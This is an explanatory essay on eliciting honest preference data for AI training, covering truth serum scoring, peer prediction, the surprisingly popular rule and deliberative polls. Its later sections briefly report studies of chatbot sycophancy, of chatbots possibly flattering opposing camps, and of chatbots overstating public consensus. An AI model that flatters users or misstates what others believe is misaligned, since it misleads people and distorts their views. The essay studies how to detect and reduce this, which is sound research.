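A developer who records only which answer a rater chose can't tell whether the rater stated a preference or guessed what other people prefer. The easiest remedy is to ask for both. Raters first answer in private, before they see any vote count, AI suggestion or comment, and then estimate how others will answer. The developer trains on the first answers and keeps the estimates separate to measure the perception gap. On the street with the speed bumps, this would yield 70% support and an average estimate of 39%. A developer who had asked only what the street's residents want might have recorded support as 39%.

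*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked AI answers. Their instructions were to use only their own opinion and ignore what the company or others might value. This is the opposite of asking image labellers to imagine how 100 other crowdworkers would respond. But an instruction can't make raters forget what they believe about others, and they may have adopted a supposed norm as their own years earlier, as some of the Princeton men seem to have done within a term.

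Asking people for their answers before they see anyone else's doesn't remove errors they already hold. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), participants' first estimates of temperatures, made before they had seen a peer's answer, were 14 to 18 degrees too low on average. The researchers could check these estimates against the actual temperatures, but nobody can check a preference that way.

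Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes how people answer for themselves. Surveys often ask for a prediction after each question, so a prediction about one topic could affect a person's own answer on the next. Asking for all the predictions at the end would avoid this.

Researchers sometimes use people's estimates of others to correct their own answers, which reintroduces the misjudgement. In *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, 31% of participants admitted to gift authorship, naming someone as an author who hasn't earned it. They guessed that 42% of the colleagues who did this would admit it, and dividing 31% by 0.42 implies a true rate of more than 70%. If they had guessed 62%, the same admissions would have implied a rate of 50%.

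### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

Privacy gives people less reason to conform, but no positive reason to be honest. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, is a payment rule meant to supply one. Respondents give their own answer and predict what percentage of people will give each answer. Their score is

ln(actual share giving the same answer/average predicted share) + α × prediction score

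The average is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Speed-bump supporters guess that 45 of the 100 households are in favor, and opponents guess 25. A supporter who knows how each camp guesses would expect 45 households to guess 45 and the other 55 to guess 25, for an average prediction of 34. Since the supporter thinks the true figure is 45, they expect "yes" to be more common than predicted and "no" to be less common. The same reasoning leads opponents to answer "no". Both camps therefore expect to do better by telling the truth, even though both badly underestimate support, whereas supporters did better by lying under the bonus for matching another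 rater.

The theory assumes a large group whose members reason from the same background beliefs, expect others to be honest and try to maximise their average score. Real respondents may do none of this, and experiments have had mixed results. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls when some outcomes paid more than others. They found that the truth serum reduced dishonest reports, while raising pay by the same expected amount did not. Schoenegger and Verheyen found no significant difference on opinion questions between people paid by the truth serum and people paid a flat fee.

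Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, expected the truth serum to make people admit to more unpopular views, but the groups with the truth serum agreed with such views less. The study asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups are simply inferior to others. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two groups with the truth serum. Everyone, including the control group, made predictions, so the prediction task can't explain the difference.

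The researchers may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. But they also told the truth-serum groups that an algorithm from MIT would detect how truthful their answers were, without explaining the scoring. People who feel watched may try harder to look good, and people can't follow Prelec's incentive if they don't know the scoring rule. So the experiment is a better test of announcing a lie detector than of the incentive.

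Explaining the payments can cause a different problem by encouraging untruthful answers. The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score people's answers against one another when nobody knows the correct ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an early test of another such method, in which the researchers showed respondents what they could earn. The respondents soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, and people with no incentive to be truthful answered more honestly than they did. However, telling the truth took no effort in that test, so payment might help more on tasks that need careful reading.

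*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons between two items, the form most preference data take. When all raters answer honestly, they earn at least as much on average as they would under any other shared strategy. But they would earn just as much if they all reversed their answers, and the method could not detect this without outside information.

A scoring method that gives honest answers the best average score may also create the wrong incentive. Neville and Williams paid a fixed bonus to the half of respondents with the highest scores, so a respondent's expected bonus depended only on the chance of reaching the top half. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which honesty gives the best chance of passing any score threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing method meets this standard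 without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions can also help find the correct answer when most people are wrong. Suppose 60% of respondents choose A and 40% choose B, but on average they predict that only 25% will choose B. B is then "surprisingly popular", and *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting it as the answer.

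Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which case is real. To get the figures above, suppose also that before consulting their own memory, people would give odds of 4 to 3 that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule,

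chance of "capital" for a yes voter = (4 × 0.9)/(4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) = 2/3

chance of "capital" for a no voter = (4 × 0.1)/(4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4) = 1/4

Yes voters therefore predict 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60%, or 80% yes votes, and no voters predict 67.5%. With 60% voting yes, the average prediction is 75%. Every prediction lies between 60% and 90% because nobody is certain which case is real. So the actual yes vote is lower than every prediction if Philadelphia isn't the capital, and higher if it is.

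Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn a majority. The rule also fails if the available evidence is misleading, because it can only find the answer that best fits what respondents know.

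None of this justifies overruling a majority's preference. In the Philadelphia case, the votes are clues to a fact that would be the same if nobody had voted. There is no such fact when the question is whether people prefer blunt or tactful answers from a chatbot. If 60% prefer blunt answers and people predicted 75%, they overestimated the majority by 15 points, but declaring tactful answers the winner for that reason would deny 60% of people what they want.

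Choosing the surprisingly popular option would also let misperception decide the result. Suppose a feed made blunt answers seem less popular, so that people predicted that 50% of others would prefer them instead of 75%. Blunt answers would then be more popular than predicted and would win, although nobody's preference had changed. Supporters of an option could help it win by making it look unpopular. The truth serum avoids this problem when it only sets payments, because the developer still counts the votes in the ordinary way.

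Preference data contain some factual questions, such as which of two answers gets a date right. A developer could use the surprisingly popular rule for those and count votes on matters of taste, but would first have to separate the two kinds of question. Many comparisons involve both, as when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder.

### Recent uses in AI

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people for *SP-Rank*. Most responses paired a person's own vote with a prediction of how others would vote. The researchers suggest using the data to train reward models. But participants ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. These rankings have correct answers and don't measure preferences, since a participant should rank a cheap painting low even if they find it beautiful.

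Using people's predictions of how others would answer usually brought the combined ranking much closer to the truth. When people ranked four items and predicted the full ranking others would give, the combined ranking's correlation with the true order rose from 0.13 to 0.54 under one voting rule. When they gave only their top choice and predicted only the most popular one, another voting rule did slightly better without the predictions. Hosseini and colleagues did not train a reward model on the data.

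Other researchers apply these methods to AI models' answers instead of people's preferences. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users. The model answered each true-or-false question several times and predicted how its other answers would be distributed, and the truth serum scored the whole group. After training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

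A related payment rule that needs no predictions had a similar effect. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect the benefit comes from paying more for rarer answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also used peer prediction as a training reward, and recovered most of the truthfulness a model had lost through malicious training. These methods could make a chatbot less likely to echo a user's mistaken idea of the majority, but they don't reveal what the majority wants.

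The surprisingly popular rule has been less useful for combining models' answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than a majority vote, and suggests that models are less prone than people to the shared errors the rule corrects.

### Polling people about what they see

Asking people about others can also reduce the number of people a poll needs. Alipourfard and colleagues, who measured how hashtags came to look more popular than they were, designed a way to estimate a trait's true frequency from such biased impressions. In an ordinary poll, pollsters pick users at random and ask whether they have the trait. In *follower perception polling*, they ask each user what share of the accounts they follow have it, and they pick users with a probability proportional to how many accounts they follow. Users picked this way followed 321 accounts on average in the Twitter data,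 compared with 124 for a typical user, so each answer summarises hundreds of people.

The method accepts some bias in return for less random error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Its bias equals the global bias, which depends on whether people with many followers are more likely to have the trait. Suppose 5% of users have the trait, the bias is 2 percentage points, and followers' answers have a standard deviation of 6 points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

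| People polled | Ordinary poll | Follower perception poll |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Polling more people reduces random error but not the bias in follower perception polling, so an ordinary poll becomes more accurate once the sample is large enough. In simulated polls of 25 people about 500 hashtags, follower perception polling was more accurate for most of the hashtags.

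Those polls took each answer from Twitter records, as if people knew exactly what share of the accounts they follow used a hashtag. Real respondents forget and shift their guesses toward the middle. If they reported a true 5% as 20%, the error would be far larger than any in the table. Alipourfard and colleagues also give an unbiased version, but respondents must give less weight to accounts with more followers, which few people could do in their heads. For preference data, the method could at most provide a rough check on how common a view is.

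### Panels, spreads of answers and public principles

A representative panel corrects for the difference between people who volunteer an opinion and people who don't, but it doesn't correct for members who hide their views because they feel outnumbered.

The developer then has to preserve the panel's disagreement. Suppose a share *s* of raters prefer answer A, and a reward model predicts that a share *q* will. A standard measure of the model's error uses the same logarithmic rule that leads text-predicting models to match the true spread of answers:

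loss = −*s* × ln(*q*) − (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *q*)

A model trained on all the labels in a 70–30 split should therefore learn to predict 70%. If the developer replaces those labels with the majority label, *s* becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as *q* approaches 100%.

Keeping the spread of ratings does not remove any conformity already in them, and the model will learn that too. A chatbot trained only to produce the highest-scoring answer will still give answer A every time, even if its reward model correctly predicts that 30% of people prefer B. To benefit those people, the developer also has to let users choose between styles or adapt the answers to each user.

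Developers can also ask the public for general principles, but the answers depend on the question. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares principles learned from raters' reasons for choosing particular answers with a set that also draws on a survey about what people value in AI. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the survey records but only 3.6% of the raters' reasons, and words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey records and 0.7% of the reasons. Raters wrote more often about directness. Developers who used only the survey would get a different picture of what the public cares about from those who used only the raters' reasons, even if everyone answered honestly. However, these are keyword counts, and people who don't mention fairness when comparing two recipes may still care about it.

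In 2023, Meta tried a more thorough kind of public input, a *deliberative poll* of 393 Americans on how chatbots should behave. The proposals covered how human-like chatbots should be, which sources they should use and how far they should adapt to each user. In a deliberative poll, organisers poll a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. Because participants give their views before the discussion, the organisers can see how much it changed those views.

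### When a change of view counts as learning

People increasingly discuss such questions with the AI models themselves. If these conversations change people's views, a developer has to decide whether to record the old view or the new one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging the change. If talking to an AI moves people the way informed discussion with other citizens does, that is some evidence that the influence is beneficial.

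Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including Meta's, and recruited 4,088 Americans. Three quarters were assigned to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. Average views on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The researchers found no such relationship in the travel group, so neither using a chatbot nor answering the questions twice explains the pattern.

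The spread of opinion followed a different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, its standard deviation fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, though that rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, but they did not test this.

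Comparing average shifts can miss this kind of influence, since a chatbot that flattered both camps could push them further apart without moving the average. Agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't prove that people learned something, since the poll's briefing materials could have had the same slant as the AI. Disagreement may be harmless if the AI had newer or better information. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls.

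The experiment also didn't ask participants what they thought other Americans believed. People in a deliberative poll hear from a varied group of citizens, while someone talking to a chatbot may hear only its account of what other citizens think. Two people could therefore reach the same view, one because of an argument and the other because the chatbot exaggerated how many people agree.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking for both kinds of belief before and after the conversation, then telling a random half of participants the true level of public support and asking everyone for their own views again. Suppose a chatbot overstates support for a proposal and users' average rating of it rises from 4 to 6. If the rating falls back to 4 among those who learn the true figure but stays at 6 among the rest, the change depended on a false consensus, and a developer should not record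 it as a considered preference. If it stays at 6 in both groups, something else persuaded the participants, and researchers would still have to check whether what the chatbot told participants was true.
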